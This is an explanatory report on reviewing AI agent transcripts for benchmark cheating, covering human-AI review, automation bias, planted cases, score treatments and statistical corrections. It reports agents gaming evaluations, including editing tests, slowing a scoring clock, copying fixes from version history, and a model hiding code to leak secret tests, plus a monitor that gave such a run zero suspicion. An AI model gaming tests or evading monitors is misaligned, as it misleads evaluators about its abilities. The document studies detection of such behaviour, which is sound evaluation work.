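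Even a crude rule-based check can add more than another AI reviewer, because its errors have different causes. For example, a program that compares the test files before and after a run doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the rules. Suppose it detects only half of the cheating, and its misses are independent of those of an AI reviewer that misses 20%. Together they miss 10%, whereas two AI reviewers that each miss 20% would together miss 12% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. The advantage disappears if the AI reviewer is also most likely to miss the cheating that leaves no trace in the files.

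## How AI assistance changes what human reviewers notice

People's errors also have different causes from an AI reviewer's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with two AI models on eight sets of questions, some of which asked whether an agent's actions were unsafe. The two models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other but only 0.41 with people's. A person should therefore add more to an AI reviewer than another AI model would. But the people in that study worked alone, whereas an evaluator's staff usually start from the AI reviewer's output, which can lead them to repeat its mistakes.

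### The work that people keep

People still choose the question, write the rubric, label the validation set, confirm the flags, settle disagreements and take responsibility for the conclusion. AI can help with most of this, for example by suggesting a clearer definition, but a person has to decide whether that definition fits what the evaluation is supposed to measure.

To settle disagreements between people who label transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest a majority vote or the Delphi method, in which experts judge separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. They also recommend looking at why people disagreed, because the rubric may need another category. CAISI stores the labels from its human reviews and uses them to test later versions of its AI reviewers. But labels that come only from confirmed flags include no cases that the earlier reviewer missed, so a new reviewer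 that misses the same kinds of cases would still do well on them.

Anyone who reads only the flagged transcripts has this problem. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, 27 of the 127 flags were correct, but people who read all 127 would not see the three cases the AI reviewer missed. Summaries don't solve this, because if the AI reviewer didn't recognise that an agent had copied its answer, it will probably describe an ordinary solution. A person could then read all 10,000 summaries without finding out about the copying.

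### What CriticGPT added

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, shows how people can benefit from an AI reviewer. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. To obtain code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. Other contractors then reviewed code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per example.

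CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people did. On naturally occurring bugs, people working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT reported the most imaginary or trivial faults, people alone reported the fewest, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, a second reviewer preferred the assisted person's review to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

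The contractors kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added new ones. They contributed mainly by removing false alarms, so the pair still depended on the model to find the bugs. People who confirm a model's flags on transcripts depend on it in much the same way.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. People who rechecked "flawless" answers without criticism lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The gap overstates how much the criticism helped people notice faults, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have agreed with criticism that was wrong.

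The study used short pieces of code, and its models are now old. It mainly found that a person can remove many of a model's false alarms but doesn't find much that the model missed. It is still reasonable to expect the same in transcript review.

### When people accept a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

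In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters decided whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common verdict.

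The researchers divided raters recruited online into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

| What the raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
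|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted passages | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| The same, with confidence as well | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

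Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the AI was right, but they lost about as much when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Only search results with quoted passages, which gave raters evidence without telling them what to conclude, significantly improved overall accuracy.

AI reviewers of transcripts often provide the same combination that misled these raters. CAISI's reviewers, for example, gave a confidence score and a justification with each detection. Suppose a person correctly confirms all 27 real cases in the example above. Working from the evidence alone, they would also confirm 10 of the 100 false flags, for a total of 37 confirmed cases of cheating. If they confirm 30 false flags after reading the AI reviewer's argument, the total rises to 57, and more than half of those are wrong.

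The effect could be larger for transcripts than for sentences. The raters spent about four minutes on each sentence, but checking a long transcript can take an hour, which makes accepting the AI's verdict more tempting. The effect could be smaller for an evaluator's staff, who usually know the subject, than for the raters, who had no special skill in checking facts.

Shi and colleagues studied tasks closer to evaluation, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They took the most common answer from three people as the human verdict. One form of AI help showed people up to three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons, but did not show Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

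| | Without help | With Sonnet's suggested answers | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Human accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans that people recognised | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

With AI help, people's overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. They also missed more unsafe plans, though they were better at recognising safe ones. Showing them alternative answers did little to prevent this. On a set of questions about detecting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the AI help may not have caused the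 whole difference.

### When the pair does better than either alone

A person improves on an AI reviewer by correcting more of its verdicts than they spoil. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, the person corrects a share c and wrongly overturns a share s, then

accuracy of the pair = a + c − s.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly. On 12.7% of all questions, unassisted people were right and Sonnet was wrong. On another 15.5%, Sonnet was right and the people were wrong, so the people's accuracy was 62.5% (65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5). Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would give 78.0%. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on only about 7% of all questions, so even perfect choices between the two answers would give about 72%.

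Evaluators have to choose between the AI's answer and people's without knowing which is right. Jain and colleagues based this choice on the AI's confidence. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority verdict of unassisted people 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

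When people also saw the search results and quoted passages, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the assisted round came later and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a third round, individuals working without assistance scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. By then, the quoted passages no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Help that suits new staff therefore may not suit them after months of reading transcripts.

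Choosing by confidence worked less well for Shi and colleagues. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. A model's confidence is useful only if it is lower when the model is wrong. In METR's tests, o4-mini gave a suspicion score of 0 to an agent that had slowed the scoring program's clock, so a system that sent only doubtful cases to people would not have shown them that transcript.

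A person and an AI working together are therefore most likely to outperform either one alone when they make different mistakes, there is a reliable way to tell which one to trust, and the person judges independently. They are likely to do worse than the AI alone when the person is less accurate but can overrule it on every item. They can do worse than the person alone when the AI is wrong and its explanation is convincing.

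### Why people miss rare cases

People can also miss cheating just because it is rare, even without an AI reviewer's influence. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. The participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

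One explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare is that they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. They may also demand more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of the effect to lapses of attention, and suggests that people whose minds wander search more slowly and less accurately. If so, a long reading time doesn't show that someone read a transcript carefully.

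*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that researchers have found the low prevalence effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images. It also affects professionals. Kunar describes a study that placed a mammogram with a known cancer among the scans in a clinical setting, where trained readers missed it 30% of the time. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. That is close to the 0.3% rate of successful cheating that CAISI published for Cybench.

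These percentages can't be applied directly to transcripts. A person looks at an image for seconds or minutes and can often recognise the target at a glance, while a transcript reader may notice cheating only after comparing messages that are far apart. A reader can also search a transcript for words. But the proposed causes should apply to reading too, and someone reading a transcript of 800 messages has many chances to stop early or lose concentration.

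Using an AI reviewer changes how rare the cases are in the transcripts people read. In the same example, cheating appears in 21% of flagged transcripts but 0.03% of unflagged ones. The effect should therefore be weakest when people check flagged transcripts and strongest when they search unflagged ones for missed cases. So if people find no cheating in a sample of unflagged transcripts, that is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

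This can get worse when the AI flags nothing. In Kunar's earlier experiments, people searched for cancer in mammograms after a computer had marked any suspicious areas. They found more cancers when the marks were right, but missed many more when the computer had marked the wrong place or nothing. A reader who knows that an AI reviewer found nothing in a transcript may likewise read it less carefully.

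### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Kunar tested whether people reading mammograms should search first and see the computer's marks afterwards. The participants were novices, and 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer. The computer correctly marked 60% of the cancers, marked the wrong place for 20% and made no mark for 20%. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before seeing the marks than when they saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms.

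The step probably has to be compulsory, because when participants could choose whether to see the marks after looking at the mammogram, they chose to see them in only 34% of trials. People may also search less carefully when they expect help later. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers looked at less of the image in a first pass before computer help than when they had no help.

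This evidence comes from medical images. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the same approach on AI outputs, especially where the model is confidently wrong. The engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro already worked in this order. They confirmed more of the flags than the researcher who judged from AI summaries, but the two reviews differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to the order alone.

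Reading every transcript in full before seeing the verdict would give up most of the time the AI reviewer saves. A faster version is to give the person the task's rules and the messages the AI cited, have them record a judgement, and only then show them the AI's verdict and reasoning. The quoted passages in the experiment by Jain and colleagues are the closest tested equivalent, and they helped without causing over-reliance. But the cited messages can look bad out of context, so the person also needs to be able to open the surrounding ones.

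### Planting known cases

Airport security screeners search for weapons that almost never appear. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and notifies the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial. Authorities use it to train screeners and monitor each screener's performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. An ordinary block had 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms remained rare.

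In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit of planting targets depended on how often they matched the kind being sought. Another experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. Planting transcripts of agents editing tests might therefore help readers notice edited tests without helping them notice a downloaded solution. Planting would be least useful for a kind of cheating that nobody has seen before.

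Planting enough cases to change what people expect would also add a lot of reading time. The planted trials raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% among 1,000 unflagged transcripts with almost no cheating, an evaluator would have to add about 333 planted ones, which would take about 200 hours to read at 36 minutes each.

A smaller number of planted cases can still measure how well people are reading. If a reader finds 18 of 20, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. This estimate is informative only if the planted cases are as difficult as real ones, and evaluators have to remove them before calculating any result.

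### Unflagged transcripts and limits on workload

Human reviewers can estimate what the AI reviewer missed by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Mixing these with flagged ones, without labels, could also reduce automation bias, because readers could no longer assume that the AI had flagged every transcript in the queue. That benefit is plausible, but none of the experiments above tested it. *The message matters* found that changing a computer's recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers, which is a reason to hide the AI's verdict completely.

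Mixing also makes real cases rarer in the queue. If an evaluator adds 127 random unflagged transcripts to the 127 flagged ones, the share with cheating falls from 21% to about 11%. In Wolfe's experiments, people missed more targets as prevalence fell across this range, so hiding the flags this way could cause readers to miss some cases they would have confirmed otherwise. Adding planted cases to the queue could offset this.

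Making people take longer is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including a compulsory delay before answering and eye-tracking feedback that showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. Shi and colleagues found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate.

Having two people read the same material doubles the amount of reading and has produced mixed results. Kunar and colleagues found that it reduced misses in mammogram searches, while Wolfe and colleagues found no reduction in the low-prevalence effect.

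The evidence for limiting workload is indirect. *Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little may reduce these misses except more time and attention. Together with the research on mind wandering, this supports shorter reading sessions and smaller queues, but none of these studies establishes how many transcripts a person can read well in a day. Evaluators could estimate this limit for their own staff by spreading planted cases through the day and checking when people begin to miss more of them.

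## How review changes the published score

After reviewers confirm that an agent cheated, the evaluator can count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure, exclude it, or close the loophole and run a new attempt. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts. It passes 50 honestly and 10 by cheating, fails 30 honestly, and fails another 10 after trying to cheat. Its score is 60% if the passes won by cheating count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if the evaluator excludes all 20 attempts that involved cheating.

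| Treatment | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the 10 cheating passes as successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | How often the agent satisfies the grader by any means |
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100, or 50% | How often the agent solves a task within the rules, given its present habits |
| Drop all 20 attempts that involved cheating | 50 of 80, or 62.5% | How often the agent succeeds when it doesn't cheat |
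| Run the tasks again with the loophole closed | Depends on the new attempts | How often the agent succeeds when it can't cheat in this way |

If a model passes 60 of 100 attempts but cheated in 20 of them, 10 of which passed, its score depends on how the evaluator handles those 20. Ignoring the cheating leaves the score at 60%. Dropping all 20 attempts raises it to 50 of 80, or 62.5%, because this removes as many failures as passes. Dropping only the 10 cheating passes lowers it to 50 of 90, or 55.6%. Readers therefore need to know which attempts the evaluator excluded.

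When a score is meant to estimate skill, the best way to handle attempts in which the agent cheated depends on when it cheats. Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly half the time and cheats only when it gets stuck. Counting the cheating as failure gives the right answer, 50%. Dropping those attempts gives 100%, because only the honest successes remain. Rerunning only the flagged attempts gives about 75%, because the agent gets a second chance whenever it was stuck. An evaluator who reruns should therefore repeat every attempt at the affected task. If the agent instead cheats immediately, without trying the task, counting the cheating as failure gives 0% for a task it could solve half the time.

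When cheating is rare, it makes little difference whether evaluators count the affected attempts as failures or discard them. If an agent passes 300 of 1,000 attempts, three of them by cheating, its score is 30.0% if those three count as passes, 29.7% if they count as failures and 29.8% if they are discarded. CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard rare violations after the run. It also added a rule to its CVE-Bench prompt that counts an attempt as a failure if it causes the required effect without using the specified vulnerability. Failing such an attempt is easier to defend because CAISI told the agent the rule in advance.

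Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual under stricter conditions. It removed each project's version history before the agent started, restored it for scoring, and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. Cursor reported a growing gap between the standard and stricter results. Some of that gap may not be cheating, because the stricter setup also stops agents from reading documentation online. Cursor also has an interest in the result, because it prefers benchmarks built from non-public code, such as its own.

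### Three time horizons for one model

The choice mattered far more when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works.

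For most tasks, METR gets the human time by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in total, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

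Before fitting the curve, METR looks for cheating. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check those runs and decide their scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

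| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the curve depended mostly on shorter ones. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

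An invented example shows why the estimates can differ so much. Suppose an agent solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the evaluator fits the curve through that success rate and the rate on eight-hour tasks. If the eight-hour rate is 60%, the time horizon is about 13 hours. At 70% it is about 30 hours, and at 80% about 280 hours. When the curve is still well above 50% at the longest tasks, the evaluator has to extend it beyond the data, and rescoring a few attempts can change the result by a factor of ten. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so two of these three estimates would be unreliable regardless of how cheating is scored.

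The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because each reflects the limited number of tasks and runs under one treatment but not the choice between treatments. The 11.3-hour estimate has an interval of 5 to 40 hours, yet another defensible method gave 71 hours. Sol's rank also depends on the choice of treatment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

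Counting cheating as failure could understate the danger, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR therefore used other evidence, benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is plausible, but it rests partly on the developer's figures and hardly at all on METR's own headline measurement.

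A later model with little detected cheating would have a narrower range of scores, but those scores wouldn't necessarily be more trustworthy, because undetected cheating counts as success no matter how detected cheating is treated. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Correcting a rate of cheating

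Even when evaluators agree on how to treat cheating, they may not know how often it happened. If people can't check every flag, the share of transcripts that an AI reviewer flags includes false alarms and leaves out the cases it missed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for these errors with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening.

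The correction uses recall and specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. The reviewer flags the real cases at a rate equal to its recall, and the innocent transcripts at a rate of 1 minus its specificity, so

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

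If a reviewer with 85% recall and 97% specificity flags 12% of transcripts, the estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.82, or 11.0%. In a set of 10,000 transcripts, the 1,200 flags would be about 933 real cases and 267 false alarms, and the reviewer would have missed about 165 cases. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they won't always.

When cheating is rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the same reviewer flags 3.3% of transcripts, the estimated cheating rate is about 0.4% with a false positive rate of 3%, but about 1.6% with a false positive rate of 2%. With a false positive rate of 5%, the formula gives a negative number, which Lee and colleagues would replace with zero. The correction is therefore of little use for rates of a few tenths of a percent, like those CAISI found, and people have to check the flags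 instead. It would be more useful for higher rates, such as the 8% to 14% that UK AISI reported.

The recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. With θ for the corrected rate and p for the flagged rate, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

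Here, r is the recall, s is the specificity, n is the number of transcripts the AI reviewed, m₀ is the number of human-labelled transcripts without cheating, and m₁ is the number with cheating.

Suppose people label 400 transcripts for the example above. The 95% margin around the 11.0% is about ±2.4 points if 300 are innocent and 100 contain cheating, and about ±2.8 points if there are 200 of each. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling an innocent transcript reduces it more than labelling one that contains cheating. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, using the results to estimate the best split, and then labelling the rest.

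The same formula can correct scores from an AI grader if "flagged" is taken to mean "passed". Lee and colleagues use the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The real difference of 40 points shrinks to 24. Without correction, such a grader makes weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse.

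### Correcting a score with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe another correction, in which evaluators don't have to estimate recall and specificity separately. The AI grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the evaluator subtracts the AI's average error on the sample from the AI's overall result:

corrected score = AI pass rate on all attempts − (AI pass rate on the sample − human pass rate on the sample)

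Suppose an AI grader passes 62% of 10,000 attempts, and people also judge a random 400 of them. The grader passes 61% of those 400 and people pass 55%, so the grader's pass rate is six points too high. The corrected score is 62 − 6, or 56%.

The margin depends on how often the AI and the people disagree. Suppose the AI alone passes 8% of the 400 and people alone pass 2%. Scoring each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, the AI's grade minus the human grade is 1 for 8% of attempts, −1 for 2%, and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The variance of the AI's grades over the full set is 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356. The 95% margin is then

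1.96 × √(0.0964/400 + 0.2356/10,000) ≈ 3.2 points

The 400 human labels alone would give 55% with a margin of ±4.9 points. To narrow that to ±3.2 without the AI, people would have to judge about 940 attempts, so the AI's grades save roughly 540 human judgements. More grading by the AI would hardly help, since the margin would still be about ±3.0 points with an unlimited number of attempts. If the evaluator used the AI's grades without correcting them, the result would be 62% with a margin of ±1.0 point, a range that looks precise but excludes the better estimate of 56%.

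A poor grader doesn't bias the corrected score, but it can make the margin wider than the human labels would give alone. If the AI alone passed 16% of the sample and people alone passed 10%, the average error would still be six points, but the margin would grow to about ±5.1. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this with a weight that the method chooses from the data:

corrected score = human pass rate on the sample + weight × (AI pass rate on all attempts − AI pass rate on the sample)

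A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the AI out. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.8 and the estimate is 55.8%.

These corrections depend on several assumptions, which evaluators can easily break:

- The sample has to be random, or stratified and weighted, because the AI's errors on flagged or short transcripts may differ from its errors elsewhere.
- The people grading the sample must not have used it to improve the AI's prompt. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the AI's predictions are independent of the data used for the correction.
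- The formula for the margin treats attempts as independent, so the true margin may be much wider if many of them are attempts at the same task.
- The human labels have to be right, because the method counts every disagreement as the AI's mistake.

The last assumption can fail unnoticed when people see the AI's verdict before they judge. Suppose this leads them to accept the AI's verdict in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. The AI then passes 4% of the sample that people fail, and people pass 1% that the AI fails, so the apparent error drops from six points to three and the corrected score rises to 59%. The margin also narrows from ±3.2 to ±2.4 points, so automation bias makes the estimate look more precise even though it is less accurate.

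### When a correction makes a comparison worse

Readers often care more about which of two models is better than about either model's score. Labelling a separate sample for each model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a grader's recall and specificity once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it. The evidence that graders treat related models differently is a good reason to doubt that this condition holds.

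Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can go wrong. He summarises a grader's quality as J = recall + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When two models share a correction, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

corrected difference = difference in the AI's pass rates / J

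Because J is normally between 0 and 1, a shared correction enlarges the difference between the two models' scores. It can't change which model scores higher, so if the AI ranks them in the wrong order, the correction makes the error bigger.

Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The grader, Mistral Large, was much better at judging Qwen's answers (J of 0.38) than Gemma's (0.09).

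| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI grades without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Recall and specificity shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Recall and specificity measured for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but its confidence interval did not include Gemma's true lead of 4.8 points. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equal and the warning signs were weaker, the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead of 8.9 points. PPI++ estimated a lead of 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

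These results come from small models and one benchmark, so the size of the errors may not carry over to transcript review, though the arithmetic does. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with an interval. He advises evaluators to make a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models, instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result.

### Modelling the grader's habits

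A corrected score doesn't reveal why the AI and the people disagreed. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois and colleagues at UK AISI estimate the effects of the grader, the model and the task together, using Bayesian generalised linear models. For verdicts of pass or fail, a model of this kind could take the form

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + agent + (grader × agent) + task

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a pass. The grader term measures how strict a grader is in general. The grader-agent term measures whether a grader scores one agent differently from the others, and the task term measures the task's difficulty.

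Separating these terms shows which conclusions are safe. A grader effect of −0.5 would lower a 60% pass rate to about 48% and an 80% pass rate to about 71%. Both scores are wrong, but the ranking stays the same. An effect that applies to only one agent can change the ranking.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method with a fictional researcher who scores 100 answers on a scale of 1 to 10 and compares her scores with an AI grader's. She finds that the AI is stricter than she is and that one of the two models being tested is better, so she can choose that model despite the grader's bias. She then adds a second AI grader to check whether each grader favours the model related to it. The results suggest favouritism, but the intervals overlap, so she would need more data to be sure.

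In a later example, a standard measure of agreement between the graders falls below zero, which usually means they agree less than chance would predict. When Dubois and colleagues adjust for how strict each grader is overall, agreement rises substantially. The graders had mostly judged the answers consistently but used different scales, so a clearer scale might help more than a new grader.

The data in these examples are simulated, so the examples show how the method works, not how biased real graders are. The method needs human scores as a standard. Without them, it can show that two AI graders differ but not which is right, and it can't detect a bias that all the graders share.

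### What a published result should disclose

Readers can't apply any of these corrections, or judge whether one is needed, unless the evaluator publishes the details of the review. Fiedler's checklist covers the statistics, and CAISI recommends publishing the review method even when the transcripts have to stay private. Together with the problems above, they suggest the following minimum:

| What to disclose | What readers can do with it |
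|---|---|
| How many transcripts people read, and how they chose them | Tell an estimate of the overall rate from a minimum count |
| The AI reviewer's name and version, its rubric and the information it received | Check whether it is related to the agent, and repeat the review |
| Recall and false positive rate, with the number of labels behind each | Correct a flagged rate and calculate its margin |
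| Whether people saw the AI's verdict before judging | Decide how independent the human labels are |
| How flagged attempts counted | Work out what question the score answers |
| The score under other treatments | See whether the conclusion depends on that choice |
| What the confidence interval includes | Avoid mistaking a narrow margin for an accurate result |

The score under other treatments takes almost no work to add, because the evaluator already has the attempts and the flags. It is also the most useful item when cheating is common. METR's report on Sol would have been seriously misleading if it had contained only the result of METR's standard method. The other items take more work, especially the error rates, which require hundreds of human labels.

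No evaluator in this field publishes everything in the table. For Sol, METR published its definition of cheating, two examples and all three results, but no figure for the cheating rate or for its reviewers' errors. UK AISI and CAISI break down cheating by model, but neither reports how many cases its AI reviewers missed.

Developers generally disclose less. Kirgis and colleagues complain that developers expect the public to trust benchmark results in model releases without evidence. They want developers to release transcripts as standard practice, with restricted access where necessary.

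Outside evaluators often see more than they can publish. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's full chain of thought and shared details of internal incidents. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that none of its conclusions changed as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Readers therefore need to know who had to approve a result as well as who produced it.

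### What outsiders can do with transcripts

Even a full account of the review can't cover problems that nobody knew about at the time. Published transcripts let other people look for them later.

In 2025, Kahn, Kreuk and colleagues reported that agents tested on SWE-bench could see later versions of a project's code in its version history, which could include the fix. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to remove the later history but had missed some of it. Removing the remaining history protected future tests but did not show how many earlier passes had come from copied fixes.

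The SWE-bench repository hosts transcripts of leaderboard submissions, so community members could assess how the loophole had affected the results, according to CAISI. They could search for commands that opened the later history, read what the agent found, and compare it with the fix it submitted. Without the transcripts, they would have had to rerun the old agents, and some of those models may no longer be available.

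Transcripts can also reveal differences in how evaluators run a test. CAISI allowed internet access when it ran SWE-bench Verified, then learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had not. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether to allow it, and nobody could have told from the scores alone that the tests differed.

Researchers can use published results to study questions that the original evaluator didn't. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had software maintainers review solutions from runs that Epoch AI had published, mixed with the original human fixes for comparison. METR didn't have to run the five models itself, and other researchers can check its conclusions against the same solutions.

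### Reasons to keep transcripts private

Publishing transcripts can also ruin a benchmark, because a successful transcript usually contains the answer. For SWE-bench, the added risk is small because the fixes are already public. For a private benchmark such as FrontierMath or UK AISI's hacking tasks, publishing one set of transcripts could make the tasks useless. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest for future tests. The evaluator has to choose the subset before anyone knows the results, or it could leave out tasks with embarrassing results.

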